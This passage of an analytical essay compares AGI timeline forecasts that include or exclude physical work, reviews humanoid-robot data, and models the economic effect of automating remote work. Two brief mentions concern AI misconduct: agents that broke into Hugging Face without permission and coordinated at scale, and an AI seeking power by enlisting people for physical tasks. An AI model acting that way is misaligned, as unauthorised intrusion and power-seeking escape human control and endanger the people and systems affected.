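The gap has also narrowed a lot in a short time. In October 2025, the median for the general question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was June 2033, more than five and a half years after the weakly general median of October 2027. The general median has since moved more than two and a half years earlier. The weakly general median slipped to June 2028 in mid-2026 and then returned to about where it started. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots or about the long Turing test, but we can't tell which from the medians.

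### Forecasts for remote and knowledge work

The clearest question restricted to remote work comes from the 2023 debate that Habryka hosted, where participants estimated when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (2027), Ajeya Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Ege Erdil's was 40 (2063).

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil disagreed about the date for reasons unrelated to robots. Kokotajlo and Cotra both reasoned from how much computing power AGI would need and when developers would have it. Kokotajlo thought AGI would need less, and expected developers to reach that amount before they ran out of chips to buy. Cotra thought turning models into working products would take more tinkering than Kokotajlo did. Erdil thought this way of forecasting had about a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no clear path to AGI, so his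 median date was decades away. All three agreed that they would expect AGI sooner if AI became much better at transferring skills between kinds of tasks.

Cotra and Erdil have since moved closer to Kokotajlo. Cotra later wrote that her dates had become substantially earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She had also overestimated how useful the agents would be to people other than programmers, which was a reason for later dates. Erdil's 2025 essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, or roughly 2045, and about a 30% chance within 10 years.

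Erdil's calculation shows how the choice of denominator can affect a forecast date. He took Dingel and Neiman's wage share for jobs people could do at home, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year in the US, and scaled it up to roughly $20 trillion for the world. He then calculated that Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in 7 to 8 years if it kept roughly doubling every year, as it had recently, though he allowed that growth could slow.

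We can learn almost nothing about physical work from the same method. On Erdil's figures, wages worldwide come to about $64 trillion, a little over three times his remote total. At one doubling a year, adding all other work, including that of plumbers, nurses and farmers, would delay the date by less than two years. This short delay can't be a serious estimate of how hard those jobs are to automate, because the method treats a dollar of plumbing as no harder to earn than a dollar of programming.

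Erdil also expects Moravec's paradox to slow AI down within remote work. In his comparison, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at research tasks that take an agent many steps. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that requires vision, remembering a lot of context and acting over long periods, all of which evolution prepared people for. If he is right, a definition that leaves out physical work still includes some work that the paradox makes difficult for AI, and AI will meet it later than one would predict from office software.

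FutureSearch has tracked changes in forecasters' median dates for the automation of cognitive labour through April 2026. Between 2023 and early 2025, most forecasters moved their medians earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who updated moved their median earlier, which the tracker's author attributes to rapid progress at Anthropic. The milestone stayed the same throughout, so a difference of two or three years between forecasts from different dates may reflect only when people made them.

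The blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He considers 2031 the most likely date. His median, 2034, is later because he leaves room for much later dates in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

He separately estimates how long it would then take for AI to actually do half of knowledge-work jobs. His median is 10 years, with a 25% chance of less than 3. His 2034 date doesn't include that wait, but another person's date for automated physical work would, so the two dates aren't directly comparable.

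### Cotra and Lee on the physical world

In 2026, Cotra debated a far more physical milestone, self-sufficient AI, with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra, by then at METR, thinks it more likely than not that such AI will exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, gives a median of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

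Unlike automating all paid work, their milestone requires machines to manage without people, even for mining and repairs, but doesn't require them to cut hair or look after toddlers. Still, the debate covers most of the reasons physical work might take longer.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly machines have spread even after they worked. Six years earlier he had seen a company's delivery robots carrying lunch around a university, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although he knows of no technical breakthrough they still needed. Waymo's driverless taxis work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from the first good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

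He also doubts that the prototype exists. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The debate's moderator cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody yet has sensors good enough to record what a hand feels, so there is little data for training a robot's sense of touch. Others answer that robots can compensate with different sensors, as self-driving cars use laser scanners to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

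Lee worries at least as much about repair. A human body heals its own cuts and works for decades, but a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week won't pay for itself, however clever it is. He says that for most factory tasks, firms already have a simpler machine that does 90% of the job more cheaply, with a person to set the box of parts beside it. He therefore expects robots and people to keep working together for a long time.

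Cotra leans towards the view that humanoid robots are less useful than people because of their AI rather than their bodies, as she thinks was the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots more useful. She expects the automation of physical work and of software to proceed in parallel, helped by large gains in general intelligence, and to end in general-purpose robots that can attempt an unfamiliar job and learn from their mistakes. She also thinks very capable AI might bypass humanoids by designing small machines modelled on living things.

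Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know the settings that stop one particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that firms will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, because automating those jobs would be profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

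This last problem is more about unwritten knowledge than physical ability. Someone who knows a machine's quirks could often explain them over the phone, so part of what Lee describes would also delay a milestone that excludes physical work. Forecasters who count unwritten knowledge as a physical obstacle will overestimate how much sooner that milestone would arrive than one that includes physical work.

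### Robots in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports, using the same firm's figures, that the total had passed 38,000 by the end of September. Fortune (2026) puts shipments for all of 2025 at a little over 13,000.

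These counts are rough. For the same half-year, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 shipments, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that claims more than 40,000 for China alone. All of these counts suggest fast growth, but the highest is about twice the lowest.

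Few of these robots do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. The last two categories together make up roughly 4,000 robots. TechNode's report puts over 70% in "industrial and commercial" use, presumably because commercial use can include robots that shopping centres rent for dance performances. The mix seems to be changing. IDC (2026) put more than 85% of 2025 deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

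Cotra suggested extrapolating production once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough. Suppose manufacturers ship 60,000 humanoids in 2026, as TechNode's report projects, and output then doubles every year. Total shipments would pass 100 million in about ten years, the low end of Lee's range for the scale-up. If output quadrupled every year, as it nearly did in the first half of 2026, reaching 100 million would take about five years. IDC expects only about 510,000 units in 2030, which implies growth of around 70% a year. The larger disagreement is about when the scale-up starts, since Lee doesn't think today's robots are the ones that will replace workers.

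The most informative test of ability came in September 2026 from the American company Figure. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work in them without new training. According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

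A second version of the software, which had not learned from Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded in only 9% of trials. It ran on the same hardware and had the same training data for the chores (爱范儿, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing housework (Koetsier, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, 2026), so it has a reason to advertise the difference. But the evaluation was blind, and a gap of 47 percentage points over 420 trials is far too large to be chance.

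A 56% success rate is impressive for a robot working in an unfamiliar house, but far too low for a paid cleaner. At that rate, a robot would finish three chores in a row about 18% of the time. Lee notes that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Humanoid robot prices are falling into a range where durability matters more. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, took in nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. If it had sold every robot and nothing else, the average price would have been about $31,000, so the real average is probably lower. Before power, repairs and supervision, a $31,000 robot costs about $3 an hour if it lasts 10,000 working hours, but $31 an hour if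 it lasts 1,000, which is more than many cleaners and warehouse workers earn.

### Bodies or software

Figure's experiment supports Cotra on one point. Both versions used the same body, so better software alone turned a robot that almost always failed into one that succeeded in 56% of trials. The experiment doesn't establish whether the other 44% failed because of the software or the hands. Figure could find out by having a person steer the same robot through the same chores. If the person succeeded 95% of the time, nearly all the remaining failures would be due to software. If the person did no better than the AI, the limit would be the body or the controls.

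Firms have in effect been running a version of that test for years. Many capable people around the world would operate a robot remotely for a few dollars an hour or less. If today's robot bodies were good enough for most manual jobs, employers in rich countries could already buy robots and hire those people to operate them. Hardly any do, which suggests that giving today's robots human-level intelligence wouldn't be enough for them to do most manual jobs.

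Suppose a cleaner costs $20 an hour, a remote operator $3, and the robot $10 an hour to run. If the robot cleans as fast as a person, the employer pays $13 and saves $7. If it works at half speed, the same cleaning takes two hours and costs $26, so the employer keeps the cleaner. Replacing the operator with a free AI of equal skill would lower the bill only to $20, which is no saving at all. (The prices are made up, but a cheap operator leaves little for a free one to save.)

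The argument has weaknesses. A remote operator works with a delay, a narrow view and usually no sense of touch. An AI running on the robot avoids the delay and might learn to control it better than any person with a joystick. Better software might double the robot's speed, which in the example would cut the cost to $10. A sufficiently capable AI could also do useful work despite clumsy hands, and Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

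Software seems to be the main limit on robots doing unfamiliar household work today, but people rarely steer robots remotely, which suggests that durability and cost will be the next limit. Even if good robot software arrives soon, robots may not take on physical jobs at once.

### How many years the exclusion removes

Subtracting one published date from another can give almost any answer.

| Forecaster, and when | Milestone | Physical work included? | Median date |
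|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | Yes | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | Yes | 2116 |
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | No | 2027 |
| Cotra, 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | No | 2036 |
| Erdil, 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | No | 2063 |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | No | About 2045 |
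| Alexander, 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 2034 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | No | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | "General" AI | One task | November 2030 |
| Cotra, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Yes | 2036 or earlier |
| Lee, 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Yes | About 2076 |

Cotra's two rows don't show how much time physical work adds, because all her dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2026. Her 2023 date for remote jobs is about the same as her 2026 date for machines that need no people at all, which would otherwise suggest that physical work adds no time.

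Kokotajlo and Lee have come closer to forecasting both dates. In the discussion that followed the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo guessed that AI would become able to do 99% of all tasks in the same year as 99% of remote ones, and possibly in the same month. He expected the first systems that could do all remote work to improve extremely fast, so that robotics would delay them only briefly. Lee thought AI could make all the high-level decisions and direct people through cameras and earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

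Excluding physical work makes the forecast date less than a year earlier for Kokotajlo and at least ten years earlier for Lee. They disagree mostly about what very capable AI could do for robotics. If thousands of AI engineers can design a better robot hand in months, the gap between the dates with and without physical work is short. If the delay comes from wearing out test robots, building factories and waiting for permits, more engineering talent helps less. Lee's examples, from delivery robots to driverless taxis, all involve delays like these, but none of them had thousands of AI engineers working on them.

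The gap also depends on whether the definition counts automatable or automated work. Lee's 10 to 20 years of building robots matter only if the work must actually be automated. If it need only be automatable, one affordable, durable type of robot is enough, and it doesn't matter that factories haven't yet built 99.9% of the robots. The Metaculus figure of three years is a reasonable guess for the gap in that case, though the evidence for it is poor. If the work must be automated, ten years or more seems more likely, because factories have to build the robots.

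## Estimating the economic effect of automating only remote work

Epoch AI counts about a third of US job tasks as remote. If AI did nearly all of these tasks and little else, the gain could be worth far more than a third of output, because AI could do a hundred times as much remote work. It could also be worth less than a third, because physical work can limit how useful the extra remote work is. For example, a hundred times as many building designs are no use if the number of builders stays the same.

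### Farming and textiles

In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett compares two industries that machines transformed. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies. Machines made it vastly more productive, and it now accounts for 1 to 2% of US output. Powered looms and spinning machines also made British textile production vastly more productive during the Industrial Revolution, but that industry's share of the economy grew.

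Economists explain the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how far buyers shift towards something when its price falls relative to something else. Suppose the price of remote work halves while in-person work costs the same as before:

- At σ = 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times as much remote work for each hour of in-person work. They pay half as much for each unit, so their spending on remote work falls by about 30% relative to in-person work.
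- At σ = 1, they use twice as much, and relative spending stays the same.
- At σ = 2, they use four times as much, and relative spending doubles.

When an activity gets cheaper, its share of the economy shrinks if the elasticity of substitution between it and other activities is below 1, as happened with farming, and grows if the elasticity is above 1, as happened with textiles.

Neither example isolates σ, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, whatever its price, and Britain could sell its extra cloth abroad. If every country automated remote work at about the same time, none could count on exports in that way.

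### Barnett's output formula

Barnett puts remote and in-person work into a standard formula for output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote labour and N the amount of in-person labour. The weight α is remote work's initial share, which Barnett sets at 0.34. A stands for general productivity and stays fixed here. The number ρ is σ in another form: σ = 0.5 means ρ = −1, and σ = 10 means ρ = 0.9. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = A × R^α × N^(1 − α).)

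Set A, R and N to 1, so that output also starts at 1. Now AI multiplies remote labour by 100, and half the people it displaces move to in-person jobs. Out of every 100 workers, 34 were remote, so 17 of them join the 66 who already worked in person. That raises N to 83 ÷ 66, or 1.26. At σ = 0.5,

Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) = 1 ÷ (0.003 + 0.524) ≈ 1.9

Output nearly doubles. The table shows the result for other values of σ. Its last column gives remote work's share of output after automation when half the displaced workers move.

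| σ | Output if half the displaced move | Output if nobody moves | Remote work's share of output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | Almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 4.8 times | 34% |
| 4 | 26 times | 26 times | 93% |
| 10 | 31 times | 31 times | 96% |

At σ = 0.5, the term 0.34/R shrinks towards zero as AI adds remote labour. If no displaced workers take up in-person work, output therefore cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. If they all do, it would reach 2.3 times its starting level.

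In-person pay would more than double in the σ = 0.5 case, which would give people a strong reason to move into in-person work, but they can't always do so quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software engineer who finds it hard to become an electrician. In the paper's most extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. This makes Barnett's assumption that half of them move look more reasonable over a decade than over three years.

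At high values of σ, output depends on the amount of AI labour rather than on how many people change jobs. Barnett thinks remote labour could grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 if data centres ran tens of billions of digital workers. He assumes each worker would need 10^14 computations a second, so one Nvidia H100 chip could run about 40 workers and ten billion workers would need about 250 million chips. The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, assumes roughly one human-equivalent per chip. At that rate, the same chips would supply about 250 million workers, and US remote labour would grow perhaps fivefold instead of a hundredfold.

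With a fivefold increase, output rises 1.7 times at σ = 0.5 and only 2.5 times at σ = 10. The value of σ therefore matters most once AI labour is extremely plentiful, and the early years of automated remote work might look much the same whether σ is high or low.

Barnett considers the high-σ case more likely. He thinks it highly likely that US output would more than double, and probable that it would grow tenfold. Over a decade, a doubling would mean growth of more than 7% a year, and a tenfold increase more than 25%. With a hundredfold increase in remote labour, any σ above about 1.4 gives tenfold growth, so his estimate doesn't require a value near 10.

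### What the pandemic showed

Barnett's first piece of evidence for a high σ comes from 2020, when roughly a third of US workers suddenly began working from home. Output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had predicted, and some of the fall came from millions of people leaving work altogether. If remote and in-person work were poor substitutes, output should have fallen much more.

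Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of workers were remote before the pandemic and 35% afterwards, and that everyone earned the same. In Barnett's formula, with α at 0.05, that shift alone would cut output by 28% at σ = 0.5 but by 4% at σ = 10. The real fall was much closer to the second figure, which points to a high σ. Barnett's own fit to US data since 2008 gives σ = 12.9, though he says to take the exact number "with a huge grain of salt".

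The calculation counts a bookkeeper who began working from home as having replaced in-person work with remote work, even though only the location of the work changed. Farm workers, warehouse staff and nurses mostly kept going to work in person. To learn how well remote work can replace theirs, we would have to see in-person work shrink while remote work expanded to fill the gap. That didn't happen during the pandemic, except perhaps in a few cases such as doctors' appointments by video.

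Barnett himself raises a version of this objection, that productivity may have held up because far more than a third of tasks could always have been done remotely, and people had commuted for a small advantage. He argues that his conclusion would still hold, because AI could then take over more work.

The two explanations lead to very different numbers. If σ stays at 0.5 and α rises to 0.46, remote work's share of wages in Dingel and Neiman's study, output rises about 2.6 times. With α at 0.65, the McKinsey Global Institute's share for all non-physical hours, output rises about 5.3 times. Both gains are enormous by ordinary standards but far smaller than a 31-fold increase.

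He also concedes that official statistics may have missed a drop in quality, for example in medical care by video. If so, output fell by more than 9%, and σ is lower than the 9% figure implies.

### Graduates and everyone else

Barnett's second line of evidence uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and non-remote work. Economists have studied the former for decades, and graduates are more likely to have jobs that people can do remotely. He cites a review of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most fell between 1 and 3, but researchers seemed to publish low estimates more readily than high ones, and correcting for this suggested a true value closer to 4. At σ = 4, the formula gives a 26-fold increase in output.

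Having a degree is a rough proxy for being able to work remotely. Surgeons and teachers are graduates who work in person, while many call-centre agents have no degree and could work from anywhere. A more serious problem is that graduates can substitute for non-graduates partly in ways that AI can't. If graduates became very plentiful, some would replace non-graduates in jobs such as driving vans or fitting kitchens, which an AI limited to remote work can't do. In Barnett's model, the people displaced by AI move into those jobs instead, and he already counts them separately.

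The estimates also come from economies where the supply of graduates changed gradually. Nobody has observed a hundredfold increase in any kind of labour, so a value that fits small changes well may be completely wrong for one this large.

Barnett bases his pessimistic bound on food, which is about as hard to replace as anything because a starving person gets little benefit from cheap refrigerators. Studies often set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between food and other goods at around 0.5. He considers this unrealistically low for remote work, but several economists who study automation use 0.5 or less as their main assumption.

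### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3. They describe tasks as "weak links", meaning that the scarcest essential task limits output. If AI provided unlimited amounts of every task except one, output would equal the amount of that one. With σ = 0.3 in Barnett's formula, automating remote work could raise output to at most 1.2 times its current level if nobody changes jobs.

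Their number rests mainly on studies of how easily machines replace labour. A review of those studies finds an average σ of 0.3, and two recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, because the measured figure includes cases where firms switch a task from people to machines. σ between tasks differs from σ between remote and in-person work, so this doesn't refute Barnett directly, but it is relevant because automation works by taking over tasks.

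They also note that a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Computing, like farming, became far more productive while its share of income shrank, at least over the past 25 years. An optimist could correctly reply that AI does far more than the computers of that period, which did a narrow range of things. The owners' share also rose during the late 1990s, from about 3.7%, as firms found new uses for computers.

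The most directly relevant evidence for a milestone limited to remote work is Jones and Tonetti's estimate that US productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. Most of the gains came from automating more tasks, because when machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks that people still do soon limit growth.

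An AI that automates all remote work but no other work is like those frozen machines. It gives the economy one large gain, and after that further improvements in the AI add little until machines can do more kinds of work. The 87% figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had to estimate which tasks firms automated in which year, and they did so by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call that measurement "heroic".

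They forecast slower change than AI companies do. If AI follows past patterns, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, income grows without limit around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise says that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. He notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one.

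Choosing a matrix, as in that example, is remote work, so weak links can occur within remote work as well as outside it. An AI that passed a strict test of remote work would have removed the ones within it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

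### A third of the work by 2030

Korinek and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's research institute, have modelled something very close to the restricted case. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and they deliberately leave out rapid progress in robotics. They set σ at 0.5. Charles Jones also co-authored this work, so it isn't independent support for a low σ.

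Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, or nearly a third of all work in the economy. GDP in that scenario is 32% larger than it would be without AI. The share of work and the GDP gain are both about a third, but this is a coincidence that results from the scenario's assumptions.

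Their middle scenario shows how the sum works. In 2030 AI is relevant to 30% of the economy's tasks by pay, firms use it on 40% of the occasions when someone does one of those tasks, and each use cuts the cost by about 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour receives 60% of output, so productivity rises by roughly

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. AI does 12% of the work, yet the direct gain is about a quarter of that, because the work was not free before and isn't free now. GDP ends up 8.3% higher, mostly because firms also invest in more computers and other equipment.

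Barnett's formula assumes that AI makes remote labour a hundred times as abundant, without accounting for the cost of chips or how long firms take to use them. His figures describe where the economy might end up after full automation, while Korinek and colleagues estimate the effect of partial automation a few years from now. Part of the gap between 1.3 times and 31 times comes from this difference and would remain even if they agreed about σ.

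Barnett suggests that his figures are conservative because AI could also speed up invention, which would make both remote and in-person workers more productive. Korinek and colleagues include that effect and find it small. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, partly because research still depends on physical tasks and discoveries take decades to add up. They call this a probable lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. Their estimate is also for 2030, so it provides little evidence about 2045.

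### Bottleneck and supplementary work

A single σ treats all in-person work as equally hard to do without, but an economy could get by with a fixed number of florists much more easily than with a fixed number of farm workers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing forever only if the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays reasonable.

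His examples of bottleneck work include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, policing, science and decision-making. His examples of supplementary work include arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and, he suspects, that of academic economists.

Restrepo doesn't sort work into remote and in-person, and his AGI can control machines to do physical jobs. Much of the bottleneck work in his examples must be done in person, while customer support and design, which language models already do for paying clients, count as supplementary. An AI could therefore pass a remote-work milestone and drive the price of customer support to nearly nothing without removing most of the limits on growth. Science and decision-making are exceptions, since they are largely remote and Restrepo counts them as essential.

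In his model, growth depends on computing power once machines have automated every bottleneck. Output then grows as fast as the supply of chips and energy, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Automating only remote work would leave some bottlenecks in place, so in-person workers would become scarcer relative to everything else and their pay would rise. Korinek and colleagues find the start of that pattern in their extreme scenario, where AI leaves pay in cognitive jobs 11.5% lower than it would otherwise have been and pay in other jobs 34% higher.

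A bottleneck in Restrepo's sense needn't slow growth much, though. If σ were 10, in-person work would meet his definition, because in-person pay would still rise without limit as remote labour grew. But output would rise 31-fold in Barnett's formula. We therefore still need an estimate of σ to know how much in-person work would limit growth.

Cunningham answers all bottleneck arguments by saying that if production is still held back by a task machines can't do, AGI hasn't arrived. This follows from his definition, which counts every task a person can do, including physical tasks done through a robot. It doesn't follow for a milestone that covers only remote or cognitive work, because a system can meet that milestone in full while physical tasks still limit production. Anyone who borrows an argument for explosive growth from AGI in the broad sense has to check that it still works when the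 definition excludes physical work such as construction.

Cunningham also discusses evidence that seems to favour the sceptics. Firms can already hire remote workers overseas for much less than they pay at home, yet this outsourcing is a small part of the economy. If cheap remote labour were so valuable, firms ought to buy more of it. Cunningham used to make this argument when he was at OpenAI, but he now thinks it confuses quantity with quality, because plenty of people work over the internet for very high pay. That seems right, since firms' use of cheap online freelancers is a bad guide to what they would do with ten thousand excellent engineers. But the same evidence does suggest that firms wouldn't find much use for that many mediocre ones.

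### Whether a hundred copies do a hundred times the work

The step where AI multiplies remote labour by 100 also assumes that the hundredth copy of a model is worth as much as the first. In a company, that depends on whether the copies can work together.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, that thresholds in coordination as well as skill determine when AI transforms the economy. Their paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a toy economy of fourteen people. Six are good at coding and bad at writing, six have the opposite skills, and two are bad at both but good at getting others to work together.

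A firm's output per person depends on its competence, which is the harmonic mean of its skills and so is held back by the weaker one. A coder working alone, with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, has a competence of 1.8. A balanced team of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. A team can therefore outperform an AI that is more competent than any of its members alone.

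Size works differently. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but people spend more time keeping each other informed. Beyond some best size, each extra person lowers output per head. In the toy economy that size is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

Human specialists have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best size for their firm is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1 = 6 people. Raising an AI's coding and writing skills above every human's makes each copy more productive, but the best size for an AI firm stays at about seven copies. If the AI's coordination score rises above 1, output per copy keeps growing with the size of the firm, so there is no best size. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm then takes over production.

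The scores are invented, and Imas and colleagues say their scenarios aren't forecasts. As evidence that current AI falls short on coordination, they cite studies in which systems made of several language-model agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, and adding agents worsened performance by 39 to 70% on planning tasks with many dependent steps. They also describe the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, about 700 of which worked together without permission. They present the incident as a failure of control, but it also suggests that agents can cooperate on a large scale when they have a reason to.

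Neither the Remote Labor Index nor GDPval tests teamwork, so a model could score very well on both and still add little when a firm runs a thousand copies. Barnett's R would then rise by much less than the number of copies, and adding up individual tasks would overstate the economic effect even if σ were high. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or the structure of industries, so wages are a sensible place to look first.

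### What the extra work would be for

Most of these models estimate how much more the economy could produce, but few account for who would want the extra output. The economist Diane Coyle makes this criticism of studies of AI in general in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She writes that growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants, so it depends on what AI will do for people.

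Her point is partly about σ. Suppose AI makes tax returns, contracts and presentations a hundred times cheaper. People wouldn't want a hundred times as many, so that work would follow the pattern of farming. They might well want a hundred times as much medical research, or software written for one family's needs, and that work would follow the pattern of textiles. Remote work includes a lot of both kinds, and the single σ in Barnett's formula averages over them. The average would also change over time, as people satisfied their easiest wants and moved on to others.

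This evidence doesn't determine σ precisely. For the first few years after AI masters remote work, a value below 1 seems more likely, because people can't quickly change occupations and firms can't quickly rebuild their operations around abundant software. That would raise output by between 20% and 100%, depending mostly on how many people move into in-person jobs. Over decades σ should be higher, since firms have time to find new uses for cheap remote work and to redesign in-person jobs around it. By then robots may also be able to do in-person work, in which case the remote-only calculation would no longer apply.

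### Why the basket of work needs a year

Uncertainty about σ complicates both growth forecasts and the AGI milestone. Suppose AGI is defined as the point when AI does half of all economically valuable work, with each kind of work weighted by what it currently earns. Suppose also that an AI automates all remote work and nothing else.

Before automation, remote work made up 34% of the total. If σ is 0.5, remote work becomes so cheap after automation that its share falls to 0.6%, and the AI scores only 0.6% despite doing all of it. If σ is 10, the share rises to 96%, and the same AI passes easily. The AI has the same abilities in both cases, so the rule measures how the economy responded to the AI rather than what the AI can do.

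If σ is low, the AI could keep improving without ever reaching the milestone. The same could happen if OpenAI's Charter is read as counting only work that people are still paid to do.

The remedy is to use a fixed set of tasks, each weighted by its pay in one stated year. With 2024 weights, the AI above scores 34% whether σ is 0.5 or 10. Korinek and colleagues' model weights each task by its share of total pay in 2024, which they chose as the last year before the use of language models spread. A later year would be a worse choice, since AI may already have lowered the pay for some of the work it does best.

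A fixed basket is useful for measuring coverage but not growth. In the σ = 0.5 case, output rises by a factor of 1.9. Valuing the new economy at the old prices would give a factor of about 35, because it would count a hundred times as much remote work at its former wage. Those prices no longer apply, since nobody would pay the 2024 rate for the hundredth contract review. Economists should therefore use the basket only to decide which work counts and how much weight it gets, and should measure output with the prices people actually pay.

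The basket also goes out of date. Korinek and colleagues allow for new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones, and assume that people in cognitive jobs do them. In ten years an AI might be able to do everything in a 2024 basket while millions of people earned a living from remote work that didn't exist in 2024. The milestone would still be true of 2024 work, which is enough for a contract or a bet. A government that wanted to know how much remote work people still do would have to draw up a new basket and publish results for both.

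## Judging whether the restricted milestone tracks risk

Some people want an AGI milestone mainly as a warning that AI may soon be able to cause a catastrophe, and care less about its effect on economic output. For them, the milestone's usefulness depends on its lead time, which is the time between AI reaching the milestone and becoming capable of the harm. If the lead time is two years, governments and companies can prepare. If it is negative, the harm is already possible when AI reaches the milestone. A lead time of 20 years isn't much use either, because people may have stopped paying attention by then.

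A milestone that leaves out physical work can give earlier warning, but whether that helps depends on how much physical work the harm requires. Hacking and AI research are done at a computer, while making a biological weapon takes skilled laboratory work. An AI trying to seize power might get people to do the physical work for it, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to run the power stations it depends on.

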